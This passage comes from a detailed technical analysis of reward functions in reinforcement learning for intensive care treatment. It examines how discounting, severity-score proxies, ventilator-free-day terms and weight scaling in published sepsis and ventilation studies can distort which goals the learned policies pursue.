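| Change in APACHE II | 0 | Only at γ = 1 |
| Change in log-odds of death | 0 | Only at γ = 1 |
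| Weighted share of readings in range | Up to 1 per step | No |
| OVISS points, if the patient survives | At least 1 per hour | No |

The simple differences fail at lower discount factors because they use Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). This adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′), a small reward for being in a good state.

To see what the missing γ does, suppose a patient's predicted risk of death falls from 20 to 10 percent and returns to 20 percent ten steps later. The log-odds reward gives 0.81 points for the improvement and subtracts 0.81 for the relapse, so the two cancel without discounting. With γ = 0.99, the value in the log-odds study, the relapse counts slightly less because it comes later, leaving a net reward of 0.08 points. This mildly favors getting better sooner, which few doctors would object to.

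DeepVent's γ of 0.75 makes the problem much bigger. Discounting over ten of its four-hour steps shrinks a later loss to 6 percent of its size. So even with the sign corrected, an improvement that lasts 40 hours would earn 94 percent as much reward as a permanent one.

The discount factor also determines how much harm the sign as printed would do. The theorem holds for any potential, even a badly chosen one, so at γ = 1, with a proper final step, rewarding rising APACHE II scores would slow learning but leave the best policy unchanged. At γ = 0.75, the same reward would make sicker states more attractive.

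Because Φ must be zero at the end, the reward at the last step must subtract the patient's remaining potential. The formulas of Raghu and colleagues and Kondrup and colleagues instead replace the intermediate reward at that step with the reward for survival or death, so the patient's last recorded score still affects the total reward, even without discounting.

If the log-odds reward were corrected this way, the additions would sum to the same total under every policy. The study has no other reward, so its program would have nothing to learn from. With the uncorrected formula and no discounting, the program's goal would be the lowest possible predicted risk at the end of the record. With γ = 0.99 and 18 steps, about 84 percent of the weight is on the risk at the end and 16 percent on the risk along the way.

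### The lactate loop

The lactate term of Raghu and colleagues fails for another reason, unrelated to discounting. Because tanh levels off, several small changes in lactate count for more than one large change of the same total size.

Suppose a patient's lactate is 6 mmol/L and falls by 1 in each of the next four steps. Each fall adds 2 × tanh(1), or 1.52 points, for a total of about 6.1. In the fifth step, lactate jumps from 2 back to 6, which subtracts 2 × tanh(4), or about 2.0 points. After 20 hours, lactate is back where it started, but the net reward is about 4.1 points. The study's records cover up to 72 hours, enough for three such loops and 12.3 points, which is not far below the 15 for survival.

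Fluids and vasopressors cannot control lactate this precisely, so a policy is unlikely to exploit the loop. A more realistic problem is that the score for a change in lactate depends on how quickly it happens. A fall of 4 earns 2.0 points in a single step but 6.1 when spread over four steps, and sudden and gradual rises of 4 are penalized by the same amounts. Doctors would generally prefer the fast recovery and find the sudden rise more alarming.

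The designers could have capped the term without creating this loop by applying tanh to the lactate *level*. With Φ = −c × tanh(lactate ÷ k), where c and k are constants, the potential lies between −c and 0, so a jump in lactate can add or subtract at most about c from the reward. The added rewards are also potential-based, as long as the formula includes γ and the last step subtracts the remaining potential.

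### Treating the measurement instead of the patient

Rewarding a measurement works well only if the measurement improves because the patient is improving. Vasopressors raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, whether or not the infection is under control. Raghu and colleagues note that few controlled trials have found better outcomes from these drugs. A program rewarded for normal blood pressure may still learn to give more vasopressors.

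Komorowski and colleagues warned against rewarding short-term targets such as blood pressure, but some designers have since done so. In *Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning*, Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri used records of 20,496 intensive care stays to compare a reward for 90-day survival with one that added points for blood pressure. They set out to show that the addition is workable and can improve outcomes.

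Severity scores can hide the same problem, because some count treatment as a sign of illness. In the original SOFA score, a patient with low blood pressure gets 1 point for circulation without a vasopressor and 3 or 4 with any dose of norepinephrine. Starting the drug can therefore raise SOFA by two or three points. The formula of Raghu and colleagues then subtracts 0.25 to 0.375 from the reward, even if the patient needs norepinephrine.

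In OVISS, the reward is biased toward vasopressin, the drug under study. Vasopressin raises blood pressure and lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, and each of these effects can earn a point. Because the original SOFA score doesn't count vasopressin, a lower norepinephrine dose can also reduce SOFA and earn 3 more points. The drug's direct effect on blood pressure can therefore lead to all three rewards before anyone knows whether the patient is recovering.

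The learned rule recommended vasopressin for 87 percent of patients in the external data, while clinicians had given it to 31 percent. Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated that following the rule would yield a higher reward than the clinicians' treatment on every part of the reward. The estimated margin was widest for norepinephrine dose and blood pressure, the two parts that vasopressin affects most directly, although their uncertainty ranges overlap with the range for mortality.

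The rule may still be right. Patients whose treatment matched it had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81) and were less likely to need kidney replacement therapy. But the result was no longer statistically significant when the team weighted every part of the reward equally. The Bottom Line also notes that earlier randomized trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths. A reward that favors the drug for its immediate effects therefore needs especially strong evidence.

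A reward based on predicted risk can also favor treatments that don't help the patient. The network learns which readings are associated with survival, not which ones cause it. If patients with normal blood pressure die less often, a drug that normalizes blood pressure will lower the predicted risk even if it doesn't lower the actual risk. The neural-network policy in the log-odds study chose the highest doses of both fluid and vasopressor 3.8 times as often as physicians did. Its developers suspected errors in the network's extrapolation. The policy of Raghu and colleagues, by contrast, used vasopressors sparingly, much as physicians did. This would be expected if SOFA penalizes the drugs, but the two programs differ in more than their rewards, so the comparison can't show how much the rewards contributed.

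A true potential-based reward would give some protection. A drug that raises blood pressure would still earn points at first, but the program would lose them when the effect wore off or, at the latest, when the episode ended, so only a better outcome would leave a lasting gain. This protection depends on the program learning accurate values for later states. If the records contain few examples of a treatment's late effects, the immediate points may still dominate.

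### Keeping the patient stable to collect points

Rewards for good readings also favor longer episodes, because points accumulate until the episode ends. For example, one patient might come off the ventilator after 48 hours and another after 97, both with readings that are always in range. Without discounting, the range reward alone gives the first patient 48 points and the second 97. A program trained on that reward alone would learn to keep stable patients on the ventilator.

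Yousuf and colleagues recognized this problem and subtracted 1 point for every hour on the ventilator. This equals the maximum hourly range reward, so the sum of the two terms is never positive. An hour with all readings in range scores 0, and an hour with three quarters of the weight in range scores −0.25. Keeping a stable patient on the ventilator longer therefore adds no reward. But death also ends the hourly losses, so another part of the reward has to make death the worse outcome.

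According to the published list, OVISS has no such penalty. The Bottom Line's reviewer calculates that a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours gets the same score for survival time as one who dies there after 44 hours. The first earns 24 points, and the second earns 44 and loses 20.

The study's discount factor of 0.99 doesn't remove the problem. Its records end when a patient has been off norepinephrine for 12 hours, leaves intensive care or reaches 120 hours. Counting only the points for survival and death, a patient whose record ends in recovery after 24 hours has a discounted total of about 21, while one who remains in shock for five days and then dies has about 64. The points for improvement may narrow the gap in some cases, but they also add up over a longer stay. The program can't easily prolong a stay through its one decision about vasopressin, but it will assign higher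 values to any choice that tended to come before long stays in the records.

Penalties for death can have a similar effect if they depend on timing. The appendix *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model* describes a reward for intensive care patients that subtracts 300 points for a death within 72 hours, 200 for one between three and seven days, and 100 for one between seven and 28 days. Delaying a death from the third day to the eighth therefore reduces the penalty by 200 points. The reward always counts those extra days as a gain, although some families would value them and others would see them as prolonged suffering.

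### When the best policy should change

The theorem shows only that shaping preserves the policy that is best under the original reward, so any faults in that reward remain. Adding a potential-based reward for kidney function to a survival-only reward might help a program learn faster, but the best policy would still give no weight to kidney damage that doesn't affect survival.

For this reason, whether failing the test is a mistake depends on what the intermediate reward is for. Raghu and colleagues state that they aim to improve survival, and Kondrup and colleagues that they aim to keep patients alive in the long term. Both use severity scores as hints about how to achieve those goals. Hints shouldn't change the goal, so the theorem is the right standard for these rewards, and neither reward meets it.

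Yousuf and colleagues instead list limiting the harm that ventilation does to the body as an objective in its own right, second to shortening the time on the ventilator. In their view, an hour of dangerously low oxygen is bad even if the patient survives. They want the reward to change the best policy, which a potential-based version would not do.

One could also defend an imperfect hint on practical grounds. The theorem is about the policy a program would find if it could calculate every value exactly, which no program trained on a few thousand stays can do. When there isn't enough survival data to distinguish between two treatments, preferring normal physiology might be better than choosing at random. This argument is reasonable where normal readings and survival go together. It fails in cases like the ARDS Network trial, where better oxygen readings went with more deaths, and it isn't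 always possible to tell from the records alone which case applies.

Designers who use a measurement as a hint can avoid much of this trouble by choosing a potential, including γ in the formula and correcting the last step. Treating the measurement as a goal is harder, because designers can't derive from a theorem whether a saturation of 90 percent is safe or how many hours of normal pH are worth a day off the ventilator. They need clinical evidence for each range and each weight.

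## Rewards for time off the ventilator

Trials of ventilator treatment have long used an outcome that combines survival with speed of recovery. *Statistical evaluation of ventilator-free days as an efficacy measure in clinical trials* (Schoenfeld and Bernard, 2002) defines *ventilator-free days* (VFD) as days alive and free from mechanical ventilation, which most trials count over 28 days. Yousuf and colleagues turned VFD into a reward for the IntelliLung project. This reward has more clinical backing than weights a team chooses for itself, but an outcome that works at the end of a trial can have different effects when a program receives it as a reward every hour.

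### How trials count the days

A patient who comes off the ventilator on day 10, and stays off it and alive until day 28, has 18 ventilator-free days (VFD). Under the usual rule, anyone who dies within the 28 days or is still on the ventilator at the end scores 0 (Verghis, McDowell and colleagues, 2023, *Re-analysis of ventilator-free days (VFD) in acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) studies*).

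Time on the ventilator would be misleading by itself, because a treatment that killed patients quickly would shorten it. Mortality by itself requires very large trials, and even larger ones as care improves and fewer patients die. A count of days off the ventilator carries more information per patient than a yes-or-no outcome, so a smaller trial can detect a benefit. The extra information is also a reason to use the count as a reward.

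Trials count ventilator-free days (VFD) differently when a patient comes off the ventilator and later needs it again. *Sample size estimation in clinical trials using ventilator-free days* (Renard Triché, Futier and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 26 trials. Of these, 35 percent counted only the days after the patient last came off, 27 percent added up all the periods off the ventilator, and the rest didn't specify a rule. Suppose a patient comes off on day 3, goes back on at day 4 and comes off for good on day 10. The first rule gives 18 VFD, and the second gives 19.

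The score for death matters more. Some trials score death as −1 instead of 0, so that it ranks below 28 days on the ventilator. Others count the days a patient spent alive and off support, with no penalty for dying later. How much this changes the result depends on the statistical method. Granholm, Kaas-Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *Use of days alive without life support and similar count outcomes*, reanalyzed a COVID-19 trial with a related measure. Scoring deaths as −1 instead of 0 lowered the estimated averages by only about 0.3 days.

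*Exploration of alive-and-ventilator free days as an outcome measure for clinical trials* (Moskowitz, Xie and colleagues, 2024) simulated trials of 1,000 cardiac arrest patients and found a much larger effect. Giving −1 to patients whose hearts could not be restarted, and 0 to those who died later, raised the chance of detecting a helpful treatment from 72 to 93 percent. That analysis used only the order of the scores, so −1,000 would have given the same result as −1. But a Q-value is an average, so replacing −1 with −1,000 would change it greatly. A designer who turns VFD into a reward therefore has to decide how many days to deduct for a death.

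### When opposite effects cancel

Because VFD adds two outcomes, a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. In *Alternative approaches to analyzing ventilator-free days, mortality and duration of ventilation*, Serpa, Bailey and colleagues (2024) simulated a treatment that cut mortality from 20 to 15 percent but lengthened survivors' time on the ventilator from 5 to 6.5 days. Per 100 patients, the five extra survivors add about 108 VFD and the other 80 survivors lose 120, so the treatment and control groups both average a little over 18. A t-test on VFD found a difference in 5 percent of the simulated trials, the rate expected by chance if the treatment had no effect.

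Serpa and colleagues also reanalyzed TEAM, a real trial of getting ventilated patients moving early. Both groups had a median of 21 ventilator-free days (VFD), although 16 percent of patients in the early-movement group died, compared with 11 percent under usual care.

Schoenfeld and Bernard thought it unlikely that a treatment that raised mortality could produce a statistically significant gain in ventilator-free days (VFD). If they are right, researchers who use VFD are less likely to declare a harmful treatment a success, but they could still miss a harm or a benefit. Novack, Beitler and colleagues (2020) proposed a ranking that puts survival ahead of days off the ventilator. In their comparison, it favored treatments that raised mortality but gave survivors more days off the ventilator less often than VFD did. *Reappraisal of ventilator free days in critical care research* recommends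 a simpler safeguard, which is to report mortality and ventilation duration separately alongside the combined score.

A reinforcement learning program has no such safeguard, because it receives only the sum. The average can also describe individual patients poorly. In HARP-2, a trial of the drug simvastatin for severe lung failure, Verghis and colleagues found a mean of 12 ventilator-free days, but the patients clustered around 0 and 25. A program could predict 12 for a patient who will almost certainly need 16 days of ventilation, or for one who will either recover within days or die.

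### The IntelliLung reward, term by term

For every hour on the ventilator, Yousuf and colleagues add up three terms:

r = range reward − 1 + w × VFD ÷ 28

The range reward is the weighted share of readings in their safe ranges, and the −1 is the penalty for time. The last term is the patient's eventual VFD, scaled by the weight w, and it adds the same amount to every hour of the episode.

When a patient goes back on the ventilator within the 28 days, Yousuf and colleagues count only the time between coming off and going back on. The patient who failed on day 4 gets 1 VFD for the first episode, where a trial would record 18 or 19 for the full 28 days. This suits a program that evaluates decisions, because the low score is assigned to the hours before the failed attempt. The rule probably affects few patients, since the data contain 12,951 episodes for 12,572 people.

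Yousuf and colleagues' rule for deaths is more controversial. A patient who dies on the ventilator gets 0, but one who comes off and dies later gets credit for the days in between. They chose this rule to separate patients who die on the ventilator from those who come off it. *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial*, the plan for a trial of telemedicine in intensive care, likewise gives 0 only to patients who die before weaning. One can also defend the rule by arguing that ventilator settings in the first week have little to do with a death in the third.

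The IntelliLung reward scores some deaths as high as some recoveries. A patient who comes off the ventilator on day 5 and dies on day 20 gets 15 ventilator-free days, the same as one who comes off on day 13 and lives. The usual trial rule would give the first patient 0. *Adjunct Low-Dose Dexmedetomidine for Sedation in Mechanically Ventilated Children* defends that rule as a way to keep early deaths from earning favorable scores. A program trained on the IntelliLung reward could learn that taking a patient off the ventilator was a good result even if the patient died two weeks later.

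Three invented patients show how the terms combine. Anna comes off the ventilator after 3 days and Ben after 21. Both survive, and both have an average range reward of 0.75. Carl has worse readings, with an average range reward of 0.5, and dies on the ventilator after 5 days.

| Patient | Hours | VFD | Reward per hour | Total if w = 0.2 | Total if w = 1 | Total if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
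| Anna | 72 | 25 | −0.25 + 0.89w | −5 (−4) | 46 (33) | 111 (79) |
| Ben | 504 | 7 | −0.25 + 0.25w | −101 (−20) | 0 (0) | 126 (25) |
| Carl | 120 | 0 | −0.5 | −60 (−35) | −60 (−35) | −60 (−35) |

The totals in parentheses use the project's discount factor of 0.99 per hour. Without discounting, only w = 1 puts the three patients in the order most people would choose. At w = 0.2, Carl's death scores better than Ben's slow recovery. At w = 2, Ben's three weeks on the ventilator score better than Anna's three days.

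Discounting restores the right order here because it gives almost no weight to most of Ben's 504 hours. But it doesn't remove either problem. If Carl had died after one day instead of five, his discounted total would be about −11, again better than Ben's −20 at w = 0.2. And if Anna had needed six days instead of three, her discounted total at w = 1 would have risen from 33 to 41.

### Why longer stays can score higher

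Yousuf and colleagues argue that giving the VFD term as a reward every hour doesn't favor long episodes, because the term goes to zero as the episode approaches 28 days. Points for survival would not shrink this way, so they consider those points unsuitable as an hourly reward.

The VFD term does reach zero at day 28, but its total over the episode first rises for two weeks. For a survivor, an episode of d days has 24d hours, and each hour pays w × (28 − d) ÷ 28. Without discounting, the total is

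24w × d(28 − d) ÷ 28

The product d(28 − d) is largest at d = 14. Up to that point, the extra hours add more than the falling hourly payment takes away:

| Days on the ventilator | VFD | Sum of VFD term, no discounting | Sum of VFD term, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 64w | 46w |
| 7 | 21 | 126w | 61w |
| 14 | 14 | 168w | 48w |
| 21 | 7 | 126w | 25w |
| 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 0.99, the peak comes earlier, at about day 7. The average episode in the project's data lasts about four days, so for typical patients the VFD term grows with time on the ventilator.

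The time penalty works against this. If R is the average range reward, the undiscounted total for the whole episode is

24d × [R − 1 + w(1 − d/28)]

Lengthening the episode changes this total, per extra day, at a rate of

24 × [R − 1 + w(1 − d/14)]

The divisor is now 14 because a longer episode has more hours but also lowers the payment for every hour in it. For a shorter stay to be better at any length, this rate has to be negative even when d is close to 0. That gives a simple condition:

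w < 1 − R

If the readings in range carry three quarters of the weight, w has to be below 0.25. If only the heart rate is out of range, R is 11/12 and the limit falls to about 0.08. For a patient whose readings are all in range, no positive w is small enough, because only the ventilator-free days (VFD) term is left. Discounting moves the peak but does not change the limit on w.

Above the limit, the best length depends on when one does the calculation. With w = 1 and R = 0.75, the undiscounted total for the whole episode peaks at 10.5 days. But a Q-value counts only future rewards. For a patient who is ready to come off on day d, another hour on the ventilator adds about

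R − 1 + w(1 − d/28)

The extra hour also lowers the reward for all the earlier hours, but those hours are past and no longer affect the Q-value. With the same numbers, the result stays positive until day 21. So 10 or 11 days looks best from the start of the episode, but on day 11 continuing looks better.

Such reversals arise here because the reward at each hour depends on how long the episode will turn out to be. They don't occur with an ordinary reward and a fixed discount factor. The 26 values that describe the patient's state also leave out the time already spent on the ventilator, so the program has no direct input for whether it is day 3 or day 20.

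Another difficulty is that the stored rewards reflect how long patients stayed on the ventilator under their clinicians' decisions. Even if the learned policy would have taken a patient off sooner, the rewards for the recorded hours are still based on the ventilator-free days (VFD) the patient actually had. The program can learn that some states and settings tend to come before high VFD, but its estimates mix the results of the clinicians' later choices with those of its own.

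### No value of w solves both problems

Keeping w below 1 − R favors shorter stays, but it also makes the net reward for every hour on the ventilator negative, and death would end those negative rewards. The IntelliLung reward has no separate penalty for death, so the only penalty for dying is the lost VFD.

Between two episodes of the same length with equally good readings, this is enough, because the survivor always scores higher. The trouble comes when a quick death competes with a slow recovery. For a recovery after d days to score better than an immediate death, the hourly reward has to be positive:

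w(1 − d/28) > 1 − R

This requires w to be greater than 1 − R, but favoring shorter stays at every length requires w to be less than 1 − R, so no value of w satisfies both conditions.

For a very ill patient, the realistic alternatives may be death within two days or survival after three weeks on the ventilator. If a reward scores the early death higher, it could raise the value of ventilator settings that tended to come before early deaths, even though the program cannot choose death directly.

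A one-time penalty for death would solve this part of the problem. With γ = 0.99, even an endless series of hourly 1-point losses adds up to only −100, so subtracting 100 points at death would always make dying at least as bad as continuing. But such a large penalty could far outweigh the range reward, the imbalance Yousuf and colleagues wanted to avoid.

How serious these problems are in practice depends on w, which the 2025 paper doesn't report. The published scores suggest that w is small. A survivor who comes off the ventilator after four days with an average range reward of 0.75 has a positive total if w exceeds 0.29, yet the clinicians' average is −8.83 and all three learned policies also score below zero. Deaths and poor readings also lower these averages, so the scores don't prove that w is small. The learned values also tended to be lower for longer episodes, which is consistent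 with a small w but could partly reflect sicker patients staying longer.

If w is small, the incentive to prolong ventilation is weak and the lack of a penalty for death matters more. A patient who died after four hours, the shortest stay in the data, would score about −3.9 even with every reading out of range, which is better than the clinicians' average.

A later version, *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports choosing the reward by multi-objective optimization, which searches for settings that serve several goals at once. This can find a better compromise, but no choice of w can meet both conditions as long as the reward has these three terms.

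### Paying at the end instead

Yousuf and colleagues also tried giving the VFD term once, at the end of the episode. Without discounting, this reward falls steadily with each day on the ventilator, so the peak at day 14 disappears. But they found that a high w made the hourly rewards irrelevant, while with a low w the final reward barely affected the values for the early hours unless γ was closer to 1. In offline learning, a higher γ can make the value estimates much less stable.

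For Anna, giving the ventilator reward hourly adds 46w to the discounted total from the start of the episode, while giving it once at the end adds only about 0.44w. A value of w that works for one scheme therefore can't be assumed to work for the other.

Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, put more detail into the final reward. Their program chooses two ventilator settings, the oxygen share and the pressure that remains after breathing out, for COVID-19 patients in Dutch intensive care units. The appendix with the penalties for death that depend on timing, *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*, belongs to this study. The full list also covers deaths after intensive care, the length of the stay and where survivors go:

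| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| Death in intensive care within 3 days / 3–7 days / 7–28 days / later | −300 / −200 / −100 / −200 |
| Death elsewhere in the hospital within 3 days / 3–7 days / 7–14 days / 14–28 days | −300 / −150 / −50 / −10 |
| Survivor leaves intensive care within 3 days / 3–7 days / 7–28 days | 150 / 100 / 50 |
| Survivor goes home | 150 |
| Survivor came from home, goes to a care facility | 50 |
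| Survivor came from a care facility and returns to one | 10 |

Survivors receive points for the length of their stay and for their destination. If Anna leaves intensive care on day 5 and goes home, she receives 250 points. If Ben leaves on day 24 for a rehabilitation center, he receives 100. If Carl dies on day 5, he receives -200. Under this final reward, every survivor scores higher than every patient who dies, which the IntelliLung reward doesn't guarantee.

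Roggeveen and colleagues wanted to improve quality of life but had too little data from after discharge to measure it, so they used length of stay as a substitute and added the discharge destination. Whether a patient goes home reflects part of recovery that VFD doesn't measure, since a patient can breathe unaided and still be unable to live independently. But it also depends on family support and on whether a rehabilitation center has a free bed, which are unrelated to ventilator settings.

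The steps between the grades are uneven. A survivor who leaves intensive care on day 8 gets the same 50 points as one who leaves on day 27, whereas VFD would distinguish between patients who came off the ventilator on those days. The penalty for a death in intensive care shortly after day 28 is twice the penalty for one shortly before it.

Some of the trade-offs are also hard to defend. For a nursing home resident who spends ten days in intensive care, returning to the nursing home earns 60 points in total and dying on a hospital ward in the third week earns −10, so survival is worth 70 points. For a patient who came from home, going back there instead of to a care facility is worth more, at 100 points.

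## How weights and discounting decide which goal the values follow

Many rewards combine points for survival with points for the patient's condition during treatment. A designer may care about both, but one part can contribute so little to the total that the learned values barely respond to it. Which part contributes too little depends on the weights, the discount factor and the number of steps left in the episode.

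### When survival drowns out safety

To compare with their own reward, Yousuf and colleagues trained a ventilation program on the hourly range reward, which lies between 0 and 1, plus a final reward of 100 points for survival or −100 for death. An average episode has 97 hourly steps, so at γ = 0.99 the final reward is discounted to 38 percent of its size at the first step. Survival is worth about 38 points there and death about −38, a gap of 76.

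Now take two patients with the same outcome, one of whom has a range reward that is 0.1 higher in every hour. This is a bigger difference than having the heart rate in range all the time instead of never. Over the episode, it adds up to

0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁶) ≈ 6.2

Even a patient whose readings were all in range every hour would gain only 62 points over one whose readings never were, which is still less than the gap between survival and death. The balance also shifts during the stay:

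| Hours left | Survival instead of death | Range reward 0.1 higher in every hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.1 |
| 24 | 159 | 2.1 |
| 97 | 76 | 6.2 |
| 304 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The two differences are equal only when almost 13 days remain.

The range reward could still matter for choosing between treatments. With 97 hours left, one percentage point of survival is worth 0.76 points, and five more hours with blood pH in range are worth 0.82. If two ventilator settings led to the same survival, a small difference in the range reward would decide between them. But the program has to estimate survival from limited data. An error of five percentage points moves the value by 3.8 points, as much as 26 hours of normal pH, so errors in the survival estimate can easily hide differences in the range reward.

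Data from sepsis patients show the same pattern. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* reports how several rewards, totaled over each stay, correlate with patient outcomes. One adds SOFA and lactate terms to a final reward for survival, much like the formula of Raghu and colleagues. Its Spearman correlation with mortality is −0.63, compared with −0.64 for a survival-only reward. Neither could get much closer to −1, because mortality has only two values and most patients survived. The extra terms didn't make the reward follow recovery more closely either. Its correlation with days alive and free of organ support in the first week is 0.30, compared with 0.38 for the survival-only reward.

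### When the next few hours drown out survival

A low discount factor shrinks the final reward's contribution to early values. DeepVent, the ventilation program of Kondrup and colleagues, works in four-hour steps over the first 72 hours, so a full episode has 18 steps. The team tried discount factors from 0.25 to 0.99 and chose 0.75 for training. At the first step, the final reward is 17 steps away and keeps 0.75¹⁷ of its size, or about 0.75 percent. With rewards of 1 for survival and −1 for death, the discounted rewards differ by about 0.015 at that step.

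The intermediate reward divides each change in the shortened APACHE II score by the score's range, which is about 48 points (a maximum of 60 for the measurements in the full score, minus 4 for each of the three removed). A one-point change in the next four hours is worth about 0.021, which is more than the discounted difference between certain survival and certain death three days later. A treatment that raised the chance of survival by ten percentage points would count for more than that one-point change only if the episode ended within about 30 hours.

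Kondrup and colleagues write that their program learns to maximize 90-day survival even though it treats patients for only 72 hours. With these settings, its early decisions depend almost entirely on the severity score. Relying on the score may still help patients if a better score in the first hours leads to better survival, but the program has little chance to learn about cases where a better score doesn't.

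The published results suggest that the team used a higher discount factor for evaluation than for training. Scored on survival alone, the clinicians' treatment has an average value of 0.502 at the start of ventilation, but with the training setting of γ = 0.75, the value at the start of a full episode could not exceed 0.0075. The program apparently learned with a horizon of hours, and the team then evaluated it with a much longer one.

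Weights alone can also make survival secondary. The sepsis study includes a reward based on NEWS2, a score from 0 to 20 that hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse. Every four hours, the program loses the patient's score divided by 20. At the last step, it loses 1 point if the patient died and nothing otherwise. With a score of 7, it loses 0.35 points per step, so three such steps add up to a larger penalty than a death. This reward's correlation with mortality is only −0.48. Its correlation with days free of organ support is 0.22, the weakest of the study's clinical rewards, so giving more weight to vital signs didn't make the reward track recovery better.

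### Why one final weight can't suit the whole stay

A reward for ventilator-free days (VFD) at the end of the episode has the same problem of scale. To see how its weight, w, affects the values, Yousuf and colleagues trained five policies for each of several weights. They then learned the Q-values with fitted Q-evaluation and checked how closely each episode's average Q-value followed its average range reward.

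When w, the weight on ventilator-free days (VFD), was zero, the values followed the range reward about as well as they did in the final design. When w was high, the values no longer followed the range reward, and when it was low, VFD barely affected the values in the early hours.

A survivor who comes off the ventilator after 97 hours has about 24 VFD, which gives a final reward of 24 ÷ 28 × w, or 0.86w. Discounting reduces this to 0.33w at the first hour, so w would have to be about 19 to match a range reward that is 0.1 higher every hour. But with that weight, the VFD reward would be worth 16 points at the last hour, when the difference in range reward is 0.1. If w were 0.12, the two would match at the last hour, but the VFD reward would be about 160 times too small at the first.

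Raising γ preserves more of the final reward in the values of the early hours. Over 97 steps, the reward keeps 91 percent of its size at γ = 0.999, compared with 38 percent at γ = 0.99. But a higher γ also makes offline estimates less stable, because each Q-value is partly based on the estimate for the next hour, and γ sets how much of that estimate's error carries over. In the worst case, an error that recurs at every step grows to 1 ÷ (1 − γ) times its size, which is 100 times at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 times at γ = 0.999. Short episodes limit this growth, but some episodes last hundreds of hours.

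A higher γ wouldn't restore the balance. Even with no discounting, the range reward would add up over 97 hours at the start of the episode and over one hour at the end, while the final reward would stay the same, so the ratio between them would still change by a factor of 97.

This is why the team gave the VFD reward at every step. With w at 0.12, a patient with 24 VFD earns an extra 0.1 points per hour, as much as a patient whose range reward is 0.1 higher. Both differences last for the same number of hours and are discounted at the same rate, so they are equal at the first hour, at the last and at any γ. The drawback is that longer stays can score higher.

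### Calculating the weights in advance

Some researchers decide how much each part of the reward should contribute, then calculate the weights from that. *HRRT*, a 2025 preprint about dialysis in intensive care, describes a program that chooses the type and dose of treatment. The final reward has a size of 10 points. At each six-hour step, the program loses c points for each point the SOFA score rises, or b points if the score doesn't change.

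The developers wanted these penalties to total about 20 percent of the final reward in a typical long stay, or 2 points. They assumed 100 steps, a net change of four SOFA points and 30 steps without any change, and they wanted both penalties to contribute equally:

4c + 30b = 2

4c = 30b

The solution is c = 0.25 and b ≈ 0.033. The developers could calculate c and b before training any program because rises and falls in SOFA cancel out, leaving only the net change.

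They estimate that the learned policy would lower mortality from 47.7 to 41.6 percent, but the confidence intervals overlap. The estimate also covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the scaling contributed.

*DeepEN* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses real stays instead of an assumed typical one. Its program recommends how many calories and how much protein and water to give intensive care patients through a feeding tube. The final reward is 15 points for survival and −15 for death, and the intermediate rewards depend on glucose, phosphate and sodium. The target range for glucose is 100 to 180 mg/dL. Before scaling, a reading of 140, the middle of the range, scores 1 point, 180 scores 0 and 220 scores −1.5, because the reward falls faster outside the range.

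The team first adjusts the three rewards so that they have similar typical sizes. It then adds up the intermediate rewards within each stay and scales them so that the median total is a chosen fraction, λ, of the final reward. The team tried values of λ from 0 to 0.5, and 0.2 worked best, which makes the median total 3 points.

*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* divides each hour's pain score by the maximum score and by the length of the stay, so the total penalty for pain can never exceed 1 unit. Death within 30 days of discharge carries a penalty of 10 units. These weights are meant to ensure that no amount of pain relief can make up for a death.

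All three calculations leave out discounting. In the dialysis example, γ = 0.99 would reduce the final reward at the first of 100 steps from 10 points to 3.7. The penalties for an early four-point rise in the SOFA score would then total about 1.6 points, or 44 percent of the final reward, compared with 20 percent without discounting. The sedation program uses γ = 0.99 with hourly steps. Discounted to the first hour, the penalties for the worst possible pain throughout a stay of about 15 days equal the penalty for a death at the end. In longer stays, they exceed it.

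The survival term still affected what that program learned. Patients whose doctors had given doses closer to those recommended by a policy trained only to reduce pain were slightly more likely to die (ρ = 0.119). For the policy that also counted deaths, the correlation was reversed (ρ = −0.316). The two policies differed mainly in how they treated patients with many other illnesses. These are correlations in past records, so they don't prove that either policy's doses changed anyone's survival.

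Matching totals has another weakness, unrelated to discounting. If every patient received 3 points for normal sodium whatever the program did, those points would meet a 20 percent target without affecting any decision. Points affect decisions only when their total changes with the treatment, and the average total doesn't show how much it changes. The target is also a judgment, because nothing in the records shows that organ function or blood chemistry should count for 20 percent rather than 10 or 40.

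### Ruling out treatments instead of weighing goals

A poorly chosen weight on intermediate rewards can make a policy worse than one trained without them. Shirali, Schubert and Alaa (2023), in *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies*, showed this in a sepsis simulator, where they could observe each policy's effect on simulated patients. Discharge earned 100 points and death −100, but they hid this final reward for 90 percent of the patients to make learning harder. They then added a reward for vital signs. Increasing its weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered the average return from 2 to −8, below that of a policy trained on survival alone. Discounting had no effect because γ was 1.

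Their remedy is to use the intermediate rewards only to narrow down the list of treatments. In the version for real sepsis patients, the program learns separate Q-values for survival and for four intermediate rewards, the changes in SOFA and in lactate over one and two steps. In each state, it combines the Q-values using random weights and picks one of the 25 dose combinations, favoring those with high values. It repeats this at least 75 times with new weights and removes every dose combination it never picked. A second program then learns from survival alone, choosing only among the remaining dose combinations.

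The researchers tested this on 20,912 stays. A setting called β controls how strict the selection is:

| β | Treatments left, out of 25 | How often the clinicians' choice remains |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.7 | 95% |
| 40 | 11.6 | 83% |
| 160 | 4.1 | 49% |

A random list of four treatments would contain the clinicians' choice only about 16 percent of the time, so the selection isn't arbitrary. At the middle setting, the selection mostly removed extreme doses and odd combinations, such as very little fluid with a lot of vasopressor.

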